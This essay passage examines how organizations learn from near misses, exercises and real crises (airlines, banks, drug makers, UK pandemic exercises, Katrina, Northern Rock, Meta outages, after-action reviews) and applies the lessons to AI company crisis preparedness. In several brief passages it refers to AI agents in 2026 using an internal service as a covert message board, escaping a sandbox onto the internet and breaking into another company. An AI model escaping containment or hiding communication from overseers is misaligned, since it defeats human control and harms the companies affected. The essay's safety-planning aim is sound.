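Airline accidents have become so rare that airlines now need to learn from near misses to keep getting safer. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied whether they do. The sample covered 64 commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Enterprise, a Utah business newspaper. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events. It compares each airline with its own record at other times, so an airline that was always unusually careful could not produce the result by itself.

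Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, people learn from a near miss only if it fits a category they already recognize and they know that events in that category have caused accidents.

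OpenAI's June 2026 alert would probably have met neither condition. Agents using an internal software service as a message board didn't fit any familiar category, and nothing like it had yet led to a serious accident. If AI companies learn the way airlines do, they will learn most slowly from the least familiar kinds of near miss.

A practice can also work many times before it fails. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 ran off a short runway at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal blast fence and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which had worked before. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway.

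Even a large collection of near misses can be hard to interpret. During one month of monitoring at four American airports, no aircraft collided on the taxiways, but aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times. The rate at Memphis was more than five times the rate at Kennedy airport in New York. Madsen and colleagues ask whether a higher rate means more danger or more skill at moving aircraft close together. An AI company that counts sandbox escapes would have the same problem, since a team that reports many escapes may be careless or just good at noticing them.

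Some of the improvement in the airline study may have come from new rules, since regulators probably pay more attention to the types of near miss that everyone recognizes. The study also shows that certain near misses came before safer periods, but it does not show how long the benefit lasted.

### Safety climate and recognition

An engineer who sees a near miss as a success has no reason to report it, so the organization has no lesson to retain. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, by Dillon and colleagues, examined whether a safety climate at NASA makes people more likely to recognize near misses. A safety climate is staff's shared impression of how much their organization really values safety. Madsen found that recognition at NASA depended partly on what leaders emphasized.

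This is one of the few findings that directly concern crisis capacity, because noticing an emergency is the first part of handling one. It is also encouraging, since leaders can change what they emphasize much faster than they can rebuild a system. But a climate that depends on what leaders emphasize can disappear just as quickly, such as when a new chief executive arrives or a competitor releases a better model. Recognizing a problem also doesn't guarantee action, since OpenAI's early sightings of the message board had not reached the leaders who responded in July.

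### Banks that nearly failed

Banks offer a better test of whether an institution can get through a crisis, because a bank in trouble has to act. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether American banks learned from trouble at other institutions. Near-failures of other banks improved a bank's later chances of survival more than outright failures did, and local cases helped more than distant ones. Failures and near-failures of thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly make home loans, were about equally useful to banks.

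A likely reason is that a bank that recovers still has managers who can explain how it did so. Unlike most managers of bankrupt banks, they enjoy telling the story. Other banks can then compare what went wrong with what seemed to fix it.

A bank's first recoveries from its own near-failures went with a higher risk of later failure. *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (Kim, Kim and Miner, 2009) found this among 2,696 American banks founded between 1984 and 1998, of which 259 failed. It counted a recovery when a bank's financial rating spent at least two quarters in the range that signals severe distress and then rose out of it. More recoveries began to lower the risk of failure only after the bank had passed a threshold.

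The threshold was 1.00 on a scale that counts recoveries and discounts each by its age, so a recovery from a year ago counts about a quarter as much as one from last quarter. Passing it did not make a bank safer than one that had never been in trouble. Kim and colleagues fitted a symmetrical curve, so for a bank with no periods of strong performance, the risk would return to its starting level only at about 2.00, and no bank in the sample got beyond 1.41. Banks that had also had periods of strong performance needed less recovery experience before it began to help.

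Kim and colleagues attribute the early harm to superstitious learning, in which managers credit a recovery to whatever they were doing at the time and then repeat it. One West Coast bank manager they interviewed doubted, during the property boom of the 2000s, that even a market crash would cause a serious crisis for the bank, because staff had been through the crash of the early 1990s. "After all, many of us paid our dues," the manager said. Kim and colleagues quote this as an example of how success and recovery might teach more together than separately. It could just as easily be an example of overconfidence, since the American housing market collapsed soon afterwards.

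Weak banks may simply be more likely both to get into trouble and to fail later. Kim and colleagues adjusted for size, capital, financial rating and the local economy, but they could not adjust for everything that makes a bank weak. They also did not observe what managers changed after a recovery. The banks were all new, though this makes them a better match for AI companies than older banks would be.

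If the result holds, it casts some doubt on the view that a single small crisis prepares a company for a larger one. Sam Altman thought the 2023 board crisis had given OpenAI some resilience. The bank study would give outsiders the most reason to doubt such confidence after a first recovery, though a dispute among directors is very different from a run of bad loans.

### Drug makers and the return of other priorities

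A company can learn a lesson properly and still give it up later to pursue another goal. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) developed this theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia shuttle disasters, in 1986 and 2003, and tested it on 146 companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of these companies, 48 had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a prominent warning to its label.

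After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on new clinical trials. Haunschild and colleagues took this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. The focus on safety faded over time, and other activities returned and led to new errors. Polidoro said in the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* that no company in the sample had managed to excel at both innovation and safety.

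Some of this decline in caution may be sensible. A company that has checked its drugs thoroughly has less left to check, and patients also benefit from new medicines. Counts of trials and patents cannot show whether a company has forgotten a lesson or finished acting on it, but the later errors suggest that forgetting explains at least part of the decline.

The researchers name several causes of forgetting:

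- Staff leave, and new executives arrive with different aims.
- A reorganization breaks up the team or the culture that held the lesson.
- Investors press for growth, and new products or lower costs come to seem more urgent than safety.
- A quiet period makes people complacent. As Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* explains, early success in preventing a repeat can create a false sense of security while the press and public move on.

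Successful prevention can weaken the caution that produced it. A company that tightens its sandboxes and then has no escapes for two years may decide that the sandboxes are stricter than necessary.

Some of the causes also suggest remedies. Pressure from journalists, campaigners and government agencies pushes companies back toward accountability, so a regulator that asks about an incident two years later may do more good than one that asks only in the first month. Keeping the people who handled the crisis also helps. Desai warns that managers may fire those involved, or even replace the whole workforce, instead of learning from the failure. Polidoro wants safety to stay prominent in ordinary decisions, even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. A company could do this by putting the time since its last shutdown test on the approval form for each training run.

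### Fewer accidents and better decisions

Launches, flights and drug approvals mostly test how well an organization prevents failures. In May 1986, a Delta rocket carrying a weather satellite lost its main engine 71 seconds after launch and broke up. A wire had rubbed against part of the booster. Better wiring would prevent a repeat, but the people on the ground had almost no time to make decisions, and the next launch would not show whether they had become better at handling surprises.

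Prevention may also last longer than decision-making skill. A redesigned part keeps working after its engineer retires, whereas experienced incident commanders usually take their judgment with them when they leave. If so, crisis capacity would fade sooner than the rocket figures suggest. Short rules about authority could be an exception because they are easy to write down, but only if people still read them.

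The bank studies come closer to measuring crisis capacity, but they don't separate a bank's ability to avoid trouble from its ability to handle it, since either can explain survival. Airline accident rates also combine the two, because a crew's quick response can turn a possible accident into a minor incident. None of these studies measured how long a warning took to reach someone with authority, or whether the resulting decision was reasonable at the time.

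Studies of how organizations learn to avoid accidents can still provide some evidence about the conditions for learning to make emergency decisions. An organization that forgets why a rocket exploded is unlikely to remember the less obvious lesson of who should have stopped the launch. A good safety record is weaker evidence that an organization has learned to handle emergencies, because a company could be excellent at avoiding accidents and have no idea what to do when one happened.

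### How quickly an AI company might forget

AI companies probably forget faster than rocket makers, since their staff, models and structures can all change within months. We can only guess how much faster. Suppose an AI company changes as much in three months as a rocket maker does in a year, and so keeps 89 percent of a lesson each quarter rather than each year. After three years it would have about 25 percent left, compared with about 70 percent at the rocket maker. If each exercise could fully restore the lesson, the AI company would still fall to about 63 percent before each yearly exercise, but only to 89 percent before each quarterly one.

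A lesson may also stop applying even if the company still remembers it. Staff might know every detail of how agents misused one internal service in July 2026, but a later model might communicate through something else. Repeating the same exercise would not fix this. Lessons about who may stop a run and how to wake that person should go out of date more slowly, because they depend less on what the model does, but they would still need checking after every reorganization.

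Repeating an activity too soon can also limit what an organization learns. *Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022) examined every satellite launch from 1957 to 2017 to study how quickly organizations should repeat an activity. Faster repetition generally improved learning, but organizations did better at a slower pace after a recent failure or when the work was new or complex. Both exceptions apply to a cyber evaluation of a new model when the previous evaluation has just gone wrong, as when OpenAI restarted quickly after the July 2026 outage. A longer gap might not have kept the agents off the internet, but it would have given someone more time to tell the leaders about the message board.

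Companies could also learn from one another's near misses, as banks did. The closest equivalent of a local bank is probably a company with similar models and sandboxes, which is likely to be a direct competitor. OpenAI's technical report gives other companies an unusually detailed account to study, including the repair that failed. But the events it describes ended in a break-in at another company, which would have been hard to keep quiet. The bank research suggests that accounts of near-failures may be even more useful than accounts of failures, but a company that caught a dangerous model in time has much less reason to publish one.

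## Whether practice carries over to a larger or different emergency

Even a lasting lesson may not carry over to a different kind of emergency. After the break-in of July 2026, for example, OpenAI's next warning might be a phone call about a contractor copying model weights. Psychologists call it near transfer when people apply what they learned to a similar situation, and far transfer when the new situation differs in important ways. An engineer who learns to stop a run in one evaluation and does it faster in the next shows near transfer. Using that experience to decide sensibly about the contractor would be far transfer. The difference is one of degree, and people can disagree about where a case falls.

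Far transfer, which means applying an idea to a very different problem, is hard even for people who have just learned the idea. In an experiment published in 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays without harming the tissue around it. One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, but most people did not think of it until the experimenters suggested using the story. Responders in an unfamiliar emergency may likewise know something useful and fail to think of it. New equipment or a standing power to stop a run should be less affected, because people can use either without first noticing an analogy.

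### How a large emergency can differ in kind

A large emergency may move much faster than the small ones before it. In September 2007, savers lost confidence in Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank. Long queues formed outside its branches, its website crashed, and its phone lines were reportedly jammed. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* calls this the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. Officials who had handled slower problems at other banks had not practiced reassuring the public within a weekend.

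An AI emergency may also involve many more organizations. A server outage usually stays inside one company, whereas a model spreading across rented computers would involve cloud providers, rival companies and several governments, most of which would never have worked together. There may also be an opponent. Unlike a hurricane, a thief or a capable model might well respond to whatever the defenders do. A company whose small crises have all been accidents has had no practice against an opponent.

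Communications may also fail, but in most minor crises the phones and internal software keep working, so people get used to relying on them. Finally, the emergency may have no precedent, in which case people argue about what is happening before they can decide what to do. Chatham House suggests that narrow technical crises in fields such as finance or cybersecurity are easier to coordinate than broad ones because people accept experts' authority. During COVID-19, by contrast, the origin of the disease was disputed and expertise became political. A company that responds smoothly to an incident everyone understands may therefore overestimate how ready it is for one they don't.

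Most of these differences appear in five cases in which an institution had an earlier crisis or exercise and then faced a real emergency.

### South Korea after MERS

In 2015, an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus, infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people and screened travelers' temperatures at the border. The outbreak severely tested the health service but was small compared with COVID-19, which arrived less than five years later.

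South Korea made large practical changes between the two outbreaks. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, lists spare beds for isolating patients, rooms equipped for ventilation and kidney dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could rapidly increase testing. South Korea also changed its law so that regulators could authorize new tests quickly in an emergency. Soon after detecting its first COVID-19 cases in January 2020, it began identifying and isolating people who might be contagious. Taiwan, which had an outbreak of the related disease SARS in 2003, also expanded testing rapidly and traced people within days.

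Only some of what South Korea learned from MERS carried over to COVID-19. The country's first large COVID-19 outbreak, in Daegu, needed more beds than the city's hospitals had, and some patients died at home while waiting for one. MERS had spread largely inside hospitals, so it was a poor guide to how many beds a city would need once a virus was spreading freely. Testing carried over better because a laboratory that can process thousands of samples is useful against almost any virus.

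Britain held an exercise on the same disease in February 2016. Participants in Exercise Alice worked through an invented MERS outbreak in England that began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. They asked how South Korea had managed its outbreak, discussed isolating people in hotels, and debated whether isolation should be voluntary. The exercise was much closer to the problem Britain faced in 2020 than its influenza plans were.

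The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan for scaling up a diagnostic test, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a cost-benefit comparison of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign them but did not. Officials partly completed some, but never finished the briefing paper or the quarantine planning. In September 2020 the department conceded that a better understanding of the response in Asia might have led it to build testing systems earlier.

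South Korea and Britain studied much the same danger within a year of each other. South Korea gained laboratories after facing a real outbreak, while Britain's meeting-room exercise produced a list.

### Exercise Cygnus

Britain's largest pandemic exercise of those years, Cygnus, ran for three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from the Department of Health, 12 other government departments, the health services of England and Wales, local emergency partnerships and six prisons. They practiced four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, during an imagined influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

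The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere, so participants practiced coping with the sick and the dead but had no chance to practice stopping the spread. COVID-19 required decisions about mass testing, contact tracing and lockdowns, and Hallett found that no exercise in any of the UK's four nations had covered these at pandemic scale. Influenza had topped the UK's list of risks since 2008, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations did not allow for COVID-19's spread by people without symptoms.

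Some of the work did carry over. After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, and the government used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. A drafted law is close to an ideal product of an exercise because it can be stored for three years without losing any of its content.

Much of the rest did not. The participants had concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic. When ministers met in February 2017, they agreed to examine a wider range of scenarios, the effects of keeping non-essential workers at home, and more radical ways to control transmission. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then drew up a work plan that omitted all three. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations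 were incomplete in Scotland when COVID-19 arrived, including testing the fit of protective equipment and expanding social care.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that learning about Cygnus and the board had reassured him. This is close to what one would expect from Lee Clarke's argument about fantasy documents, although the participants in Cygnus had reported bad news plainly. A minister who knew only that an exercise had taken place and that a board was handling the results could still be reassured.

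Britain's assumptions about scale were another weakness. After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, England commissioned four centers for dangerous airborne diseases, each with two beds. When Public Health England spoke of testing on a large scale for such diseases, it meant a few hundred people. These arrangements worked for the small outbreaks they were built for, and Hallett praises them for that. But turning a system that traces the contacts of three Ebola patients well into a national one requires different laboratories, software and contracts, not just more staff.

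Real experience had misled Britain as well. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was mild for most people, and Hallett thinks it gave governments a false sense of security. During Cygnus, seven years later, participants relied on their memory of swine flu, an easier emergency, instead of consulting the written plans.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for Hurricane Pam, an invented storm with 120-mile-per-hour winds that would flood New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. Probably few exercises have come closer to the event that followed. One difference was that the planners imagined water coming over the levees, but in Katrina many of the flood defenses broke.

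Participants in Pam spent much of their time planning search and rescue, shelter and medical care, and some of these plans helped in 2005. State health officials, for example, set up staging areas where rescued people could get treatment before moving on. The worst failures involved problems that Pam's planners knew about but had not solved. They expected many residents without cars to stay behind and knew that tens of thousands of people would need transport, but the state had not secured the buses and drivers to collect them.

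The evacuation by car went much better, and a real near miss probably helped more than the exercise did. Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans in September 2004, two months after Pam, and residents who tried to leave sat in traffic for hours before the storm turned away. Louisiana then revised its plan for running all highway lanes out of the city, and more than a million people got out of the region before Katrina. Ivan did the city little harm, but everyone could see that the evacuation had gone badly, which is probably why the near miss did not lead to the complacency that a simple account of near-miss bias would predict.

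### Exercises before the run on Northern Rock

The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority shared responsibility for dealing with failing banks in Britain. In 2004 they held an exercise in which a major financial institution ran short of cash, as Northern Rock did three years later. The National Audit Office's *The Nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) records what they did with the results.

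According to the report on the exercise, nobody had thought much about who would deal with an insolvent bank whose failure could endanger others, or how. The economy was doing well, and the Treasury did not treat the problem as a priority. In 2005 the authorities concluded that the law in effect allowed them only to rescue such a bank or let it fail, and that these options would not be enough in a crisis. After more exercises in December 2006 and March 2007, they decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks, and in May they agreed to prepare a consultation on it. They published the first discussion paper in October, after the run had begun in September.

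Very little seems to have carried over. The authorities had correctly identified the gap in their powers, but officials facing the run had the same powers as in 2004. The Treasury Committee also found that senior officials had not planned how to announce the government guarantee of deposits that eventually stopped the run. Savers were queuing because they did not know whether their money was safe, so the announcement was part of the remedy.

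The Treasury was also short of people. Its financial stability team had one senior civil servant and 16 other officials before the crisis, and three leaders handled Northern Rock in turn. Outsiders who dealt with the team praised its members' talent but found the turnover difficult. Officials who had worked on the 2003 rescue of British Energy, a power company, brought useful experience. This may be a modest example of far transfer, because restructuring a power company is not much like stopping a bank run.

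The exercises had shown officials which legal powers they lacked, but Parliament granted those powers only after the run on Northern Rock. It passed emergency legislation within months, in February 2008, and the Treasury nationalized the bank the next day. When Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, failed that September, the government used the new powers to break it up over a weekend. Interest in rehearsing faded even after the crisis. BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?* reports that a parliamentary committee later criticized the authorities for holding too few war games.

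### Meta's storm drills

Meta, then called Facebook, began its disaster drills after a near miss. In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy came within 30 miles of one of its three major data centers and within a few hundred miles of another. Losing either would have been devastating, according to Meta (2023), and the company started a disaster recovery program. In Dillon's terms, its leaders treated Sandy as a vulnerable near miss.

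*Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes storm drills, in which engineers cut off a data center or a whole region while it is serving users, to make sure the rest of the system can carry the load. In a gentler version, the drain test, software moves traffic out of a data center several times a week. The first drain tests took more than ten hours and caused numerous problems. With practice and better software, engineers could move all user traffic out of any data center in under 40 minutes, and the software helped them through more than 100 real data center outages. Practice clearly carried over well to emergencies that resembled the drills.

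Veeraraghavan and colleagues also stated that the approach assumed a disaster would affect only a fraction of the infrastructure. They thought this reasonable because most natural disasters are local. They also introduced software changes gradually, location by location.

The assumption failed on October 4, 2021, when an engineer's command during routine maintenance accidentally disconnected the backbone, the network that joins all of Facebook's data centers. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. The servers that tell the rest of the internet how to find Facebook could no longer reach the data centers, so they automatically withdrew themselves. Facebook (2021) explains that this also broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally use to investigate outages. Engineers could not connect remotely, so the company sent people to the data centers, where strict physical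 security slowed them down. The outage lasted more than six hours.

The storm drills did help at the end, when engineers restored service. Restarting every service at once could have caused new failures through a surge in traffic and electricity use. Engineers had often practiced bringing a disconnected region back gradually, and they now did the same for the whole system without another general collapse. They handled this step much better than the loss of the backbone, which they had never rehearsed. This evidence comes from the company, which had reason to present its drills favorably, but it gives a specific account and acknowledges the gap in its practice.

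Afterwards the company widened its practice. To avoid relying too heavily on a single event, the team that runs its monitoring software examined dozens of smaller incidents for common causes (Meta, 2023). The team also considered building a smaller backup monitoring system on another company's infrastructure, but decided against it partly because on-call engineers would be less familiar with that system and so less effective with it in a severe outage. Other teams began practicing the shutdown of an entire region's power and the loss of two regions at once. The first power test revealed a fault in the software that controlled the shutdown, which responded to its own signal and switched itself off too early.

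A later incident tested some of this. A faulty update caused the program that manages one data center's computing jobs to stop them, including one it depended on, so engineers could not reverse the update in the usual way. They moved users' traffic elsewhere and restarted the program with a recovery tool the company had already tested. In *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) think the incident would have been substantially worse without that preparation. The company has since made recovery drills mandatory for the team, because engineers rarely need the tool and might fumble with it under stress. Meta's *Lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) describes another type of storm drill, for power cuts without the few hours' warning that earlier plans assumed.

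### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases on three possible explanations. Some of the entries are judgments, particularly about how closely a scenario matched the emergency.

| Earlier practice | Did the scenario match? | Did powers or supplies change in time? | Were the same people in post? | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, MERS | Partly | Yes | Some were | Testing, tracing and isolation |
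| Britain, Cygnus and Alice | Cygnus poorly, Alice fairly well | Mostly not | Senior officials yes, ministers mostly no | A draft law and some planning |
| Louisiana, Pam | Closely | Mostly not | Mostly yes | Some rescue and medical plans |
| British bank exercises | Fairly closely | No | Partly, with high turnover during the crisis | Little |
| Meta, storm drills | Closely for the restart, badly for the lost network | Yes for the restart, no for access | Unclear | A controlled restart |

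The results track changes in powers and supplies most closely. South Korea had built laboratories, Meta had software and spare capacity, and both used them. The British bank authorities knew which power they lacked but still did not have it when they needed it. The same happened with buses in New Orleans and mass testing in Britain. People in these cases had often learned the right lessons but could not act on them.

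Narrow scenarios also did harm. Cygnus began too late in its simulated pandemic for participants to consider stopping it, and Meta's drills left out the failure that eventually happened. Organizers tend to choose scenarios they are already thinking about. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios FEMA used concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of what the country needed. But a closely matching scenario was not enough to ensure a good response. Pam and the 2004 bank exercise were close to the real events, and Alice even involved a coronavirus, yet the response was poor each time. South Korea responded well after practicing a scenario that matched only partly.

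The two explanations are connected, because people buy supplies for the emergency they have imagined. Britain's eight beds are an example. South Korea's laboratories were more useful because they could test for a virus that nobody had seen before. A supply or power that works in several kinds of emergency can carry over to a new one even when the people involved have not thought much about it.

Keeping the same people in their jobs only partly explains whether practice carries over. Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana, Mayor Ray Nagin of New Orleans and Michael Brown, the director of FEMA, held their posts during both the Hurricane Pam exercise and Hurricane Katrina. In Britain, the most senior civil servant at the health department and the head of the Cabinet Office's emergency secretariat held theirs during both the Cygnus exercise and the start of the pandemic. Continuity may have helped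 South Korea, where Jeong Eun-kyeong, who led the disease control agency in 2020, had worked on the MERS response and been disciplined afterwards but not dismissed. It may also have helped Kennedy, whose advisers were largely the same during the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis. Experienced people seem to help most when they also have the means to act, which the British officials mostly lacked.

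The cases also give some support to the view that real crises teach better than exercises, but this is because they force governments to act and has little to do with skill. MERS, Ivan and the run on Northern Rock made governments spend money or change the law, while Alice, Pam and the bank exercises left much of that work undone. Officials can put off acting on an exercise's findings indefinitely, especially when things are going well. Mild crises did not force such changes either, and swine flu mostly made Britain feel safer.

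### Cases chosen with the outcome known

Five cases cannot show whether practice carries over, particularly since all of them are famous for how they ended. Someone looking for a successful response to COVID-19 finds South Korea and then notices its earlier MERS outbreak. Canada had a SARS outbreak in 2003 that killed 44 people, and it created a national public health agency the next year, yet it entered 2020 short of protective equipment. If the table had included Canada instead of South Korea, the evidence that a real crisis prepares institutions for a later one would look much weaker.

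Public inquiries add to the problem because they look for ignored warnings and have the power to find them. Suppose 80 percent of exercises leave important recommendations unfinished, and this doesn't affect how the next emergency goes. An investigator who examined five failed responses would still expect to find unfinished recommendations in four of them, and would probably blame the failures on them. To find out whether unfinished recommendations matter, somebody would have to look just as hard at emergencies that went well, but governments rarely hold public inquiries into those.

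Countries also differ in many ways apart from their preparations. South Korea's border and quarantine measures differed from Britain's, and its public had a recent memory of a frightening disease. The laboratories mattered, but nobody can say exactly how much of the difference they explain. Comparing the two steps in Meta's outage is more reliable because the same engineers handled both on the same day, but restarting a network gradually may be easier than repairing one without access to it.

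Expert opinion before an emergency is not a reliable guide to preparedness. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic.

### Studies of whether exercises improve performance

A better test would track many organizations that held exercises, and similar ones that did not, and compare how they handled real emergencies. Very few researchers have managed anything like this, because major emergencies are rare and nobody can predict where they will happen.

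One way to sort the studies is by the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model, which many educators use to evaluate training: whether participants liked the training, whether they learned something, whether they later behaved differently, and whether results improved. If an AI company ran a shutdown drill, an engineer's enjoyment of it would be evidence at the first level, and the ability to recite the 30-minute rule would be evidence at the second. Following the rule during a real alert would be evidence at the third. The fourth would require evidence that the company had contained real incidents sooner.

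Most research on health emergency exercises concerns the lower two levels. Elena Skryabina and others surveyed research on these exercises in a 2017 scoping review. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, a later study by Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), describes growing evidence of benefits immediately after an exercise, such as better knowledge of plans and roles, but little evidence about real emergencies. It cites three earlier studies that discussed the effect of exercises on a real response, and describes them as fairly descriptive and lacking in rigor. Responders' own opinions were often the main evidence. There may therefore be almost no studies that measured performance in a real event independently of participants' opinions.

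Newer reviews have not changed this much. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a 2025 rapid review, considered 353 search results and 86 studies from the 2017 review. Only 15 met its criteria, but the others were not necessarily bad, because the review was limited to lessons on how public health agencies should run exercises. One of the 15 drew on 31 US tabletop exercises, using participants' self-evaluations, evaluation forms, debriefings and after-action reports. These sources can show that an exercise was well run, but not that anyone later handled an outbreak better.

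*From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (2026), which maps public evidence on health emergencies in Europe, shows a similar gap. It records 21 observations on exercises and learning, each linking a document to a capability. Ten included evidence of a policy and 13 of an established mechanism, while seven included a completed exercise and only one included evidence from a real event. These are counts of documents, and an agency may be better prepared than its documents show, though outsiders would have little basis for saying so.

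The 2020 study by Skryabina and colleagues is the most useful of these because a real attack soon followed the exercises it examined. In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises for an attack with many casualties. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to an invented bombing and shooting at Manchester airport, with 187 casualties. On May 22, less than two months later, a suicide bomber attacked a concert at the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and leaving 116 others needing medical treatment.

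The researchers surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Thirty-six of the 86 had taken part in an exercise. They and the others gave similar answers on 17 of the study's 18 main measures, including how well they had performed, how clear their roles were and how well their organization had communicated. The exception was how well their personal training had prepared them, which exercise participants rated at 3.61 on average and the others at 3.06. That difference (p = 0.001) remained statistically significant after the usual correction for the chance that one of 18 comparisons would show a difference by luck.

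The results could mean that the exercises made people feel prepared without making them perform better. Skryabina and colleagues draw a much more favorable conclusion, calling them strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. "Objective" is hard to defend because every measure came from the responders. Still, the similar scores may hide a real benefit. Some participants said they had helped colleagues who had missed the exercises, so the exercises would have raised both groups' scores. A comparison with a city that had held no exercise would have been better, but that city would have needed to experience a similar attack.

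The interviews are more persuasive than the survey because they describe particular decisions. Exercise Socrates had tested a new plan that told each hospital in advance how many casualties it would receive. The plan was still in development in May, but officials used it on the night because they had seen it work, so hospitals did not have to wait for a phone call asking how many patients they could take. One clinician kept space in the operating theaters for people with head injuries, and said this was a direct result of the exercise. Staff had also fixed some basic problems with blood supplies beforehand. These accounts suggest changes in behavior, the third level of the Kirkpatrick model, although nobody measured those changes independently.

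The operational exercise, Socrates, seems to have helped more than the tabletop, Elsa. Of the 28 respondents who took part in Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who took part in Elsa. This is weak evidence, because eight people attended both and commanders and nurses may have needed different things. The comparison is still relevant to AI because most AI exercises so far have been discussions.

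Manchester was also close to a best case for transfer, because the exercise and the attack were similar, involved the same hospitals and came eight weeks apart. One responder, who had panicked for a few minutes before finding a card with instructions, doubted that the response would have gone as well six months after the exercise. England's health service requires a major live exercise only every three years. If an attack is equally likely at any time in that period, the chance that it comes in the two months after the exercise is 2 in 36, or about 6 percent.

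An AI company could produce better evidence than this, because its on-call engineers regularly deal with real alerts. It could hold a surprise drill for a randomly chosen half of its on-call teams, then compare how quickly and sensibly the two halves handled ordinary alerts over the next six months. That would measure what people did instead of how prepared they felt. It would still test only near transfer, so the company could not assume from good results that its engineers would recognize an emergency unlike any they had seen.

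## Whether reviews turn an event into changed practice

Britain's health department never assigned the 12 actions from Exercise Alice, and the officials who rehearsed a bank failure in 2004 still lacked the powers they needed when savers queued outside Northern Rock. In both cases people had recorded the right problem, but little changed. An after-action review should prevent this by making someone responsible for fixing the problems people noticed. Experiments show fairly convincingly that reviews help people improve at a task they are practicing. It is much less certain that reviews change an institution after a rare crisis.

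### How a review works

The US Army developed the after-action review from two older practices. During the Second World War, S. L. A. Marshall interviewed soldiers after combat to record what had happened and improve later operations. By the early 1970s, units also received a "performance critique" after exercises. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, senior leaders delivered these critiques as lectures, usually negative, and the Army came to see them as counterproductive. In the after-action review, adopted in about 1975, the leader asks open questions and the soldiers work out for themselves what went wrong.

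Army officers were slow to accept after-action reviews. The Army's chief of staff estimated that acceptance took a decade, according to *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (2023). The turning point was the Gulf War, when small groups of soldiers began reviewing their missions on their own initiative, in foxholes or around vehicles in the desert.

Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018), in *Debriefs*, describe five steps that the Army follows at its Combat Training Center. Suppose an engineer at an AI company stops a run at two in the morning and the alert turns out to be false. The review might go like this:

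1. The group states what it meant to happen. The engineer should have reached someone with authority within 30 minutes.
2. It agrees on what did happen, moment by moment. The logs show that the engineer called two people who did not answer, then waited 40 minutes before stopping the run alone.
3. It looks for the causes of the results, good or bad, and may concentrate on one or two issues. The engineer waited because nobody had said whether on-call staff could stop a run without approval.
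4. It considers what to learn and what to keep doing. The engineer saved the logs before stopping the run, and others should do the same.
5. It looks ahead to the next mission. Another evaluation starts on Monday, with a different engineer on call.

An Army unit in training can use a lesson the next morning, but an AI company may not have another serious alert for months, so it also needs a written record. *Testing early warning and response systems through a full-scale exercise in Vietnam* describes how the organizers produced one. Staff held a quick discussion, known as a hot wash, at each site as soon as the exercise ended, and a fuller review after all activities were over. They used the notes from both, along with the evaluators' forms, to write a report and a corrective action plan.

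For the false alarm, the plan might have three entries.

| Finding | Action | Owner | Due | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer did not know who could stop a run | Give on-call staff written authority to stop any run | Head of research | 7 days | Ask three on-call engineers what they are allowed to do |
| Nobody answered the phone | Have the system call a third and fourth person automatically | Head of security | 14 days | Send a test alert at night without warning |
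| Nobody could tell whether the model had reached an outside server | Record every outgoing connection from the sandbox | Infrastructure lead | 30 days | Make a harmless connection and look for it in the record |

The check exists because people can complete an action without fixing the problem. A weaker review would have recommended "better communication", which is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been done.

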